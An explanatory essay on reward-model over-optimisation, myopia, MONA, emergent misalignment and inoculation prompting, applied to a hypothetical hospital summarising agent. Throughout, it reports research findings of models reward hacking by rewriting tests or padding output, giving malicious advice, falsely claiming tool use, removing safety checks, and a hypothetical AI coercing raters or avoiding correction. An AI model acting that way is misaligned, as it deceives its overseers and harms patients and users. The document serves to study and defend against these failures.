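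This probably happened because the reward model was accurate only for the kinds of play it had seen. When the first agent found a loophole, the judge saw clips of it and marked them down. The new agent learned by a different route and found loopholes that nobody had corrected. Ibarz and colleagues also saw some temporary exploitation with an updated reward model, especially when the labels contained errors. The exploitation persisted only when they froze the feedback.

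This is good evidence for updating, but the judge in most of these runs was a program that couldn't misjudge the score. Human judges did clearly worse than the program in three games. When they tried to encourage promising moves, they sometimes created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, they also penalised the character's death, which the game's score doesn't. More feedback of this kind wouldn't make the reward more accurate.

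*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a similar problem with summarising agents. These agents trained while people were still giving feedback, which kept the reward up to date, but they mostly copied text from the source. The researchers often disagreed with the labellers' judgements. The labellers liked copying, so the reward reflected the wrong idea of a good summary.

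In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent labellers a large batch of comparisons, retrained their models on everything collected so far, and then repeated the process with another batch. They also gave the labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

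Working in batches also suits Hubinger's procedure. The hospital can freeze the reward model for one round of training, collect comparisons of the agent's new summaries, refit the reward model and inspect it again before the next round. The inspectors can reuse their padding and allergy tests on the latest agent's summaries. But they have to inspect the reward model every round, and if an inspection takes weeks and a round of training takes a day, the hospital will be tempted to skip some inspections.

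### When a higher score means a worse summary

Even within a single round, the agent can train for too long. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by training an agent to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, a task much like the hospital's. Their method worked well at first. People preferred the summaries of an agent with 1.3 billion parameters to those by the posts' writers 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated examples.

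They then trained a series of agents against an earlier version of their reward model, each more heavily than the last, and asked labellers to compare the agents' summaries with the writers' summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people's opinion of them fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated, so a higher score tended to mean a worse summary. This over-optimisation occurred on a narrow task, with a reward that had been useful until then.

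Stiennon and colleagues also tried ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. Optimising for ROUGE stopped improving summaries sooner than optimising for the learned reward did, and at a much lower quality. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries by models that had only imitated examples. On summaries by agents trained with feedback, it matched them only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the learned reward models matched them 62% of the time. A reward's accuracy therefore depends on which model wrote the summaries, so the hospital has to keep measuring it on the current agent's work.

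Human comparisons are too expensive to trace this rise and fall in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a large reward model play the part of the human. They treated its scores as the truth, had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained agents against the smaller models and watched what happened to the true score. For reinforcement learning, the results fit this formula:

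R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in true reward since the start of training, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the agent has moved from its starting model. For each summary the trained agent writes, we can divide the probability that it writes that summary by the probability that the starting model would. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over many summaries. A value of 20 means that the trained agent is typically about 500 million times as likely to write its summary as the starting model was. In a 200-word summary, this makes each word only about 10% more likely.

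The numbers α and β depend on the reward model and its data. Broadly, α determines how much the agent gains and β how quickly further training erodes the gain. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula gives:

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

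The peak is where the slope, α − β − β ln d, equals zero. This gives ln d = α/β − 1 = 1.5, so d is about 4.5. The gain falls to zero when α = β ln d, which gives ln d = 2.5, so d is about 12.2. Whatever the values of α and β, the agent loses all its gains at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Meanwhile, the learned reward keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so developers who watched only that score would think the agent was still improving.

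Gao and colleagues offer two main explanations for the gap between the scores. The first is random error. If a summary's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both vary by the same amount, then on average only half of any increase in the score comes from higher quality. This kind of error slows progress but can't make the summaries worse.

They attribute the decline mainly to the agent producing responses outside the range that the reward model learned from. For example, if the longer answer was better in every comparison, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The hospital's 200-word limit would at least restrict how far the agent could exploit this.

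Larger reward models had a smaller β, so agents could train against them for longer before the true reward fell. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size barely did better than chance. Training on the same comparisons several times made no difference. The hospital's 3,000 comparisons would be only just above that threshold. Its doctors also make mistakes, whereas the labels in this experiment always matched the true score. However, Gao's reward models had to judge responses to a broad range of instructions, so discharge letters may need fewer examples.

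The size of the agent mattered less. An agent with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to train a stronger agent against the same reward, though two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

Gao and colleagues also caution that their agents weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and that the formula may not hold for agents that are. Language models have become much more capable since 2022, so the hospital shouldn't assume that its agent will follow the same curve.

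The hospital can't avoid over-optimisation by choosing DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The formula fits about twice as well as a simple quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so an inspector who removes a length bias should expect the agent to find something else to exploit.

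### Penalties, early stopping and fresh human checks

The usual way to limit over-optimisation is to charge the agent for moving away from its starting model. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty from the score of every summary:

training reward = r − λ ln(p_agent / p_start)

Here r is the reward model's score, p_agent and p_start are the probabilities of the summary under the trained agent and the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper writes λ as β, which is unrelated to the β above. The penalty keeps the agent's summaries similar to those the reward model learned from, and it discourages the agent from writing the same kind of summary every time.

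The best possible agent under this rule writes each summary with a probability proportional to p_start × e^(r/λ). In the hospital's test for length bias, padding raised the score by 0.5. With λ at 0.1, training could multiply the odds of a padded summary over a plain one by about 150. With λ at 0.5, it would multiply them by only 2.7. But the penalty doesn't distinguish improvements from exploits, so a summary that scored 0.5 higher because it was clearer would get the same boost.

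A serious change in the agent's behaviour can also produce only a small KL divergence. Suppose the starting model leaves out a patient's allergy 5% of the time and the trained agent always leaves it out. That adds ln(1/0.05), or about 3, to the KL divergence on letters that should mention an allergy. If one letter in ten should, the average rises by only 0.3, far below the 20 at which the true reward peaks in the table.

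In Gao's experiments, the penalty improved the true reward no more than stopping early would have. At any given distance, agents trained with the penalty had a higher learned reward than agents trained without it, but no higher true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the exact training settings. If the result holds for the hospital, the developers can use whichever method is more convenient, but they still need to find the right place to stop.

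They can't calculate that from the formula in advance, because they don't know α or β. They can save a copy of the agent at regular distances from the starting model, have doctors compare the two models' summaries, and go back to the best copy once the doctors' preference for the agent's summaries starts to fall. At $8 per comparison, 200 fresh comparisons would cost $1,600 per copy. Chance could still move the measured preference by about seven percentage points either way, so they would notice a collapse but might miss the first signs of decline. They would also need to repeat the separate allergy test.

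Fresh comparisons are more useful if the hospital also retrains the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the true reward. In the example above, four rounds covering a distance of 4.5 would add about 2.5, raising the gain from 1.8 to 4.3. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They derived this prediction from the formula rather than from an experiment, and it must fail when the rounds become very short.

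The hospital could also skip reinforcement learning, have the starting model write n summaries of each letter, and keep the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n sampling, can also over-optimise, following the formula R(d) = d(α − βd) with its own values of α and β. Its KL divergence from the starting model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 1.8 for the best of 16 summaries. In Gao's experiments, reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak true reward. But best-of-n leaves the network unchanged, so optimising for the reward can't give it a new goal. That seems a good reason to try it first on a narrow task.

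None of these measures helps when the doctors themselves approve of the wrong thing. Gao's experiments used the labeller's own score as the true reward, so they measured the gap between the reward model and its labeller, but not the gap between the labeller's choices and what people want.

### How far ahead the agent should look

The developers must also decide how much of the future the agent's reward covers. Hubinger thought the reward might have to be myopic for his myopia check to work. If training rewards the agent for planning over many steps, inspectors can't expect to find that it optimizes for only one step.

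He distinguishes per-step myopia from per-episode myopia. Let r_t be the reward at step t, and let T be the last step of the current episode:

| | What the agent tries to maximise at step t | What this rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step myopia | r_t | Giving up reward now to gain more later, even within the same job | Gaming the score for the current step |
| Per-episode myopia | r_t + … + r_T | Behaving well in this job for the sake of a later one | Harmful plans that pay off before the job ends |
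| No myopia | Rewards in this episode and later ones | Nothing | Behaving well in training to pursue another goal afterwards |

Per-step myopia is the stricter condition, and it excludes a lot of useful behaviour. An agent planning a patient's discharge might book a blood test for Monday so that a doctor can adjust a dose on Friday. If the benefit appears only in Friday's reward, an agent with per-step myopia has no reason to book the test. Per-episode myopia allows this planning, as long as both days belong to the same episode. Hubinger warns that per-episode myopia could be much harder to verify, because it may be less natural behaviour for a network. A network that has learned to plan ahead to Friday would have to ignore later rewards only because the episode ends there.

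For the hospital's summariser, the distinction depends on what counts as a step. In Stiennon's experiments, each token was a step and the reward came only at the end of the summary, so an agent with per-step myopia would have no reason to prefer one opening word to another. If the developers count the whole summary as a single action, every episode has one step and the two kinds of myopia are the same. Either way, the network writes one token at a time and may plan several sentences ahead, so inspectors would have to check that its planning stops at the end of the summary.

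*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to get some foresight without training the agent to look ahead. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer thinks about later steps, and the agent just tries to do well on the current one.

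Suppose the hospital splits its task in two. The agent first lists the important facts in a letter, then writes a summary, which a reviewer checks against the list. With a full list, the summary scores 1.0. If the agent leaves awkward facts off the list, the summary is smoother and scores 1.4, because it still includes everything on the list. Ordinary reinforcement learning would teach the agent to leave those facts off. Under MONA, the overseer judges each list when the agent writes it, and might give the full list 0.9 and the shortened one 0.2. The summary's score doesn't affect how the agent learns to write lists, so the agent learns to write the full list.

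In one of the paper's cases, a coding agent earns points for passing tests but can replace those tests with ones that always pass. If the agent sets up the tests before writing the code, ordinary training rewards it for making the tests easy. With MONA, an overseer who wouldn't approve of easy tests can remove that incentive, even without foreseeing what the agent would do with them. More generally, *MONA* argues that the agent has no reason to learn strategies the overseer can't understand, because they earn no extra approval and probably take some effort to carry out.

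This protection reduces performance whenever the agent could have found a better strategy than the overseer. Suppose an unusual way of ordering the list would raise the final score to 1.3, but the overseer doesn't see why it helps and gives it only 0.6. The agent will keep using the ordinary list. Developers can reduce this loss by letting the agent learn from more of the later rewards, but that leaves more room for plans that nobody intended.

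MONA also does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. A list that looks complete but isn't could still fool the overseer, just as the robot's empty hand fooled people watching through the camera. *MONA* treats such single-step exploits as easier to deal with, and they probably are when a doctor can check the list against one letter. But if the hospital trains a second reward model to predict the overseer's approval, the agent can over-optimise that model too.

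Myopia also affects whether to freeze or update the reward model. An agent that cares only about the current summary has no reason to block an update or to influence the feedback behind tomorrow's reward, so the hospital can update its reward model more safely if the agent really is myopic.

### Training too much and stopping too soon

In *Reward Function Design*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the danger of too much training in terms of what an agent wants. He considers a hypothetical "brain-like" AI with a fixed reward function, much like people's innate dislike of pain, and a learning algorithm that gradually shapes the AI's desires to predict that reward. With enough shaping, the desires fit the reward function too well, including its errors. If human feedback is part of the reward, the AI might kidnap people's families to force them to give it good ratings.

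The feedback used to train the hospital's agent has the same weakness. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. A reviewer can mark down an invented fact only if she notices it. As long as she catches every mistake, an agent that avoids inventing facts gets the same feedback as one that avoids only the inventions she would notice. When she misses one, the second agent scores higher, so further training favours it.

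Byrnes thinks that simply ceasing to shape the agent's desires after a fixed time is too crude a remedy, because it replaces one set of problems with another. What the agent wants when learning stops depends partly on the order in which it learned things. For instance, stopping early could preserve a habit of summarising only the first page of each letter, which training on more varied letters would have corrected.

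Its concepts may also extend to new cases in unexpected ways. Suppose the agent has learned what counts as an important fact from letters about familiar drugs, and the hospital then introduces a new treatment. The agent may fail to treat the side effects as important, and if training has ended, nothing will correct the mistake. Hubinger's rule that the agent should halt in unfamiliar situations might prevent this, but only if a detector flags an ordinary-looking letter about a new treatment as unfamiliar.

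Byrnes suggests blocking only certain changes to an AI's desires, in certain situations, though he doesn't claim to have a complete solution. People sometimes do this themselves, as when someone refuses to try an addictive drug to protect their present desires from a reward that would change them. An AI that did the same could preserve a good goal or a bad one. For example, an agent that had already learned to prefer unnoticed errors might avoid situations in which a reviewer would correct it.

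This is an argument about future systems, supported mainly by comparisons with people. Byrnes thinks its central worry would also apply to language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, but the hospital's summariser would learn most of what it knows from general text and doctors' examples. Still, the argument identifies a gap in the over-optimisation curves, which measure the quality of the agent's responses but not its goals. Two agents with different goals can write equally good summaries for a long time, so the copy that doctors like best may not have the safest goal. The hospital should therefore keep the earlier copies and give its inspectors several to compare.

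## Whether narrow training stays narrow in a general model

The hospital's developers could train a new network only on discharge letters, or they could fine-tune a general language model, which means continuing its training on examples of the task. Hubinger did not discuss this choice in 2020. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best systems in any one field are now general systems, and that most specialised models are fine-tuned general ones.

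Training a general model on discharge letters adjusts the same network that answers questions about money, politics or computer code, so a system trained on a narrow task isn't necessarily narrow. Reviewers who see only summaries wouldn't notice if those other answers changed.

### Learning the task from nothing

Michaud and colleagues tested whether a network can learn a narrow task from examples of that task alone. Their networks classified strings of 0s and 1s by whether the number of 1s in certain positions was odd. Four simple tasks used four positions each, and a composite task used all sixteen. Of the 40 networks trained on equal amounts of all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, while none of the 40 trained on the composite task alone did.

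The simple tasks probably act as stepping stones. Sixteen bits contain an odd number of 1s exactly when an odd number of the four groups do, so a network that can already solve the simple tasks only has to combine four answers. Without the simple tasks, it has to discover all sixteen positions at once.

The researchers call this task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad range of text. But summarising discharge letters seems closer to the composite task. It takes English and medical knowledge that a few thousand letters probably won't teach, so the hospital will almost certainly start from a general model.

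### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice on questions unrelated to code. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts evoked coding. Betley's group named the effect emergent misalignment.

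Models trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed normal. In the original tests, models trained on the same insecure code also stayed normal if the users in the training data had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The flawed code alone was apparently not enough to cause the effect; it also mattered whether the answer looked like something a malicious or careless assistant would write. The effect varied between models and, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), was most pronounced in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

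Fine-tuning on wrong answers in fields other than code can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct answers, obviously wrong answers or subtly wrong ones. Both kinds of wrong answer caused misalignment in every field, and correct answers didn't. One model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

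The subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than the obviously wrong ones. This matters for the hospital because a busy reviewer is much more likely to let through a plausible mistake than an absurd one.

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate supplied answers. The hospital would do this with its doctors' example summaries, but most of Hubinger's procedure is reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, by training o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with an automated grader that gave high scores to incorrect answers. The model grew more misaligned as training went on, although the only feedback it received was a numerical score. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training, whereas earlier safety training had made no real difference in the supervised fine-tuning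 of GPT-4o.

That grader was designed to reward wrong answers, whereas the hospital's reward model would mostly reward good summaries and make occasional mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that training on a score can cause emergent misalignment, but it doesn't establish that training on the hospital's score would do so.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and it has to be able to continue text by all sorts of people, including villains. The leading explanation is that fine-tuning on insecure code makes such code more likely partly by strengthening a character who would write it, and the same character would also recommend fraud. The training loss covers only the coding answers, so it doesn't penalize the change elsewhere.

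Wang and colleagues found evidence for this using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They looked for the features whose activity increased most after fine-tuning. One of these, labelled "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some of the o3-mini models also mentioned a different persona, such as a "bad boy", in their written reasoning.

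Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

A model could in principle learn something narrower, such as "write insecure code when the user asks for Python". Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that training reaches the general solution much more easily, judging by that solution's efficiency and stability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite that result and look for training schedules that teach the narrow data with less harm to the model's other behaviour. They varied how the size of the training steps rose and fell, then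 searched for pairs of runs in which one had learned the narrow data at least as well as the other but behaved better. On test sets of 200 or more questions, the best pair differed in behaviour by only about 4 points out of 100. In most cases, the better a model fitted the harmful data, the worse it behaved on everything else.

The damage was uneven, but Zhang and colleagues could partly predict it. A model's activations on a question before fine-tuning explained between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers became afterwards. Questions whose activations overlapped more with those of the training questions also shifted in more similar ways. The study covers only supervised fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights, and mostly one family of models. Still, it suggests that the hospital should concentrate its tests on requests that resemble discharge letters but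 aren't.

### Whether harmless training has the same effect

The hospital doesn't intend to train on bad summaries. The evidence on ordinary narrow training is mostly reassuring, though there are exceptions. In experiments by Betley's and Wang's groups, training on secure code and correct advice had no such effect.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about art, music and literature, with answers that expressed odd preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, even though nothing in the data was harmful. Training on popular preferences did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that the model treats the odd answers as a sign of ill intent, which fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a character.

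Fine-tuning on human writing seems to cause a different problem. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real people's answers and code, some models became both incoherent and misaligned after only 5 to 10 training steps. This happened nearly as much with good data as with bad. Among models that gave few incoherent answers, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. The "toxic persona" feature also stayed fairly inactive. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers before training, incoherence and misalignment both decreased, so the cause may be text that differs from what the model would write.

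Zhang and colleagues got less reassuring results when they fine-tuned models on answers from an online chemistry forum, using either the answer with the most votes or the most downvoted one. Both sets caused broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. This could be the same problem with human text, but their harmfulness score was supposed to ignore incoherence.

The starting model also matters. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data as much as tripled that rate. The hospital's doctors would write the example summaries by hand, so the hospital should ask the model the same general questions before and after fine-tuning, and check whether the answers are harmful and whether they still make sense.

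### When the agent learns to cheat

Reward hacking is a more likely source of trouble than deliberately bad data. For example, a model might pad its summaries because padding scores well. A model that learns to cheat on one task might become worse in other ways.

Narrow supervised fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment, depending on the training data. Taylor and colleagues built a dataset of answers that exploit the grading method, along with a control set of similar answers that don't. When Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on each set, only the exploits caused broad misalignment.

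Wang and colleagues got a milder result. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated by changing, skipping or hard-coding the tests. They also examined a relative of o3-mini that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning because its grader didn't detect changes to the tests. By the end of training, it cheated about 80% of the time. Neither model gave any misaligned answers on the main set of questions, but both claimed more often to have used tools they didn't have and were more likely to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a goal. An identical model trained with a stricter grader hardly ever cheated and showed these behaviours less often.

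The two results probably differ partly because they came from different tests, since Wang's group counted only clearly malicious, illegal or unethical answers. For the hospital, the milder result may be more worrying, because an agent that falsely claims to have checked the patient's drugs would do well on a test with questions about world domination.

The case closest to a real product comes from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that learned to cheat in the company's own reinforcement-learning setting. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model became misaligned more broadly. Safety training with human feedback then removed the misalignment from conversations that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

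A few bad training examples may be enough to start the process. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task that separates passing the tests from getting the mathematics right, so they could count every case of cheating. Open models learned to cheat when just 1% of the supervised fine-tuning examples contained a cheat. The cheating came back during later reinforcement learning, which made it more frequent and spread it beyond the original task. The hospital also uses supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so its doctors should check the example summaries for shortcuts before the agent sees the reward model.

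Most of these results involve code, where rewriting a test is plainly cheating. MacDiarmid's group suggests that a model links reward hacking with misalignment because of associations it learned in pretraining. If so, exploits that resemble known bad behaviour should lead to broader misalignment more than others do. For example, learning to invent a reassuring medical test result in a summary might have a larger effect than learning to write wordy summaries. Nobody seems to have tested this with a reward model learned from doctors' preferences.

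### Cleaner rewards and mixed-in data

The stricter grader for o3-mini is the simplest remedy, because training won't reinforce an exploit that earns no reward. This makes inspecting the reward model more valuable, since a flaw found this way could have affected more than the summaries.

Small numbers of mistakes may also be tolerable. Wang and colleagues trained models on 6,000 answers, varying the proportion that were incorrect. Misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when only 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. The "toxic persona" feature became more active at 5% incorrect answers, a level at which no test of behaviour found a problem. They also found that 35 more steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, reduced the insecure-code model's share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the share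 to 0.5%.

Dubiński and colleagues give reason to doubt such low numbers. They applied similar remedies, then added a cue from the training data to the test questions. For example, they asked the insecure-code models to answer as a Python string.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
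| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the recipe experiment, the cue could be as slight as mentioning a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The last row also qualifies the earlier comparison in which requested insecure code seemed harmless. GPT-4.1, at least, did become misaligned, but showed it only when the question resembled the training data. GPT-4o showed hardly any misalignment.

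Dubiński's group calls this conditional misalignment. They suggest that fine-tuning changes the model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts, and that good data removes the general ones more thoroughly. The remedies still help, and training on ordinary chat afterwards left less than one misaligned answer in 200 even with the cue. But a developer who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data is unlikely to guess which cue to try.

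The hospital's agent reads discharge letters all day, and a discharge letter is the cue, so the hospital can't hope, as a company with a general chatbot might, that users will rarely supply it. Hubinger's halting rule wouldn't help either, since the agent should treat these letters as familiar. But the hospital knows what its training data looks like, so it can put its general test questions on its own letter template, such as whether the agent would hide a mistake from a patient.

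### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the behaviour they don't want, then remove it when the model goes into use. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Once the instruction was removed, the model answered in capitals but still in English.

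They think it works because the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. For illustration, suppose a model has two possible answers to a request and gives the bad one a probability of 5%. Training it to give the bad answer pushes with a strength of 0.95. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 90%, the push is only 0.1, so the model is under much less pressure to change in general. In the experiments, an instruction that described the bad behaviour worked, but a similar one that left it out did not.

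Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. To prevent the behaviour itself, the instruction has to name it. In another paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) did this for reward hacking by asking for code that would pass only the tests provided. Across four settings, their models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and still gained most of the intended ability. Instructions that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training also worked better during it, so developers can choose between instructions without training a model on each one.

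Both groups used supervised fine-tuning. The main figure for reinforcement learning comes from MacDiarmid's work at Anthropic, where inoculation reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Anthropic has begun using inoculation to train its Claude models. To apply it, the hospital might tell the agent during training that a padded summary is acceptable as long as it scores well.

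*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) lists several drawbacks of inoculation prompting, one of which applies only to reinforcement learning. An agent has to find an exploit before training can reinforce it, and an instruction that permits exploits may lead the agent to search for them. The hospital could then end up with more padding than without the instruction. Inoculation can also suppress traits that the developers wanted to keep. The paper's alternative uses a small set of added weights, instead of an instruction, to produce the unwanted trait during training, but the basic version preserved less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did.

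The inoculation instruction can also become a cue for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question uses a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. After inoculation with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, most of the models hardly ever did so. When the instruction was put back, the rate rose to close to 100%. Telling the models never to adopt an unexpected character could also trigger the behaviour.

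The researchers found smaller effects in conditions closer to Anthropic's. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so. Restoring the instruction produced misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, as in reinforcement learning, and 21.6% of the time when another model had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers helped cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. They didn't test reinforcement learning itself.

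Developers might prefer to change the association between cheating and bad character directly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried this by training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The documents didn't protect it from emergent misalignment. A prompt is in the model's context when it cheats, which may be why prompts work better than documents the model was trained on earlier. Researchers have also tried removing unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning, but someone has to identify those concepts first.

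### Making the model narrow in ability too

All of these remedies leave the model general. A more thorough approach would remove every ability not needed for discharge letters. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark compared two ways of doing this.

In distillation, a small new network learns to reproduce a large model's output probabilities on examples of the task. In pruning, developers delete parts of the large model that the task doesn't seem to need. They can give each neuron g a score,

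s_g = |average task loss with g − average task loss without g|

and delete the neurons with the lowest scores. Some further training on the task then repairs the damage.

Skills usually share neurons, so pruning can't remove an unwanted one cleanly. Michaud's group trained networks on two separate families of the odd-or-even tasks and pruned them to keep only one composite task. Often, even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could without harming the wanted task, a little training could still bring back some of the unwanted one. The two skills shared neurons, though how much they shared varied a good deal between networks.

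The researchers got better results by training with a penalty before they pruned:

total loss = task loss + λ Σ_g √(sum of the squared weights of neuron g)

The square root makes the penalty smaller when weights are concentrated in a few neurons. Weights of 3 and 4 give a penalty of 5 if they belong to the same neuron and 7 if they belong to different ones. Training on the wanted task with this penalty concentrates the skill in fewer neurons and lets the weights of the others shrink to zero. After this training, the odd-or-even networks did not regain the unwanted task, however much the researchers pruned.

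Language models were harder to narrow. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model, to specialise it in predicting Python code. For a given model size and amount of training data, this gave better results than distilling a larger model or training from scratch, so pruning is a reasonable way to get a compact specialist. But the penalty was less efficient than pruning and retraining alone. After moderate retraining, deleting neurons at random also worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest estimated scores. This suggests that Llama has no separate set of Python neurons, because if it did, the choice of which neurons to delete should have mattered.

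Michaud's group also didn't measure what its pruned language models could still do outside Python. A hospital that pruned its summariser would have a smaller network for its inspectors to examine, but it couldn't assume that the unwanted abilities had gone. To check, it would have to try to bring them back with a little training, as Michaud's group did with its smaller networks.

Whether a strong narrow model is possible may depend on what general ability consists of. If a language model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to extract the ones needed to write a discharge letter. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark warn that if the model's intelligence comes from a single algorithm instead, it could be hard to make a narrow system as capable as a general one.

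## Making the agent stop outside its training distribution

Suppose a letter about a four-year-old reaches the hospital's agent by mistake. The reward model was trained on letters about adults, whose weight seldom matters, so it gives higher scores to summaries that leave the weight out. But a child's family doctor needs the weight to check the doses. The agent writes a fluent summary without it, and the reward model gives that summary a high score.

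Hubinger's condition for outer alignment allows such mistakes, as long as the agent halts in unfamiliar situations. But the agent itself judges which situations are familiar. If it mistakes the child's letter for an ordinary one, the condition fails no matter how well the reward model scores adults' letters.

A situation here includes both the letter and the summary, so the hospital needs to check both. Gao and colleagues attributed over-optimisation mainly to responses outside the range that the reward model had learned from, and an agent can produce such responses even from ordinary letters.

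### Keeping the skills and losing the goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in unfamiliar situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This is harder to spot than a breakdown, which developers would soon notice. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, as skilfully as before.

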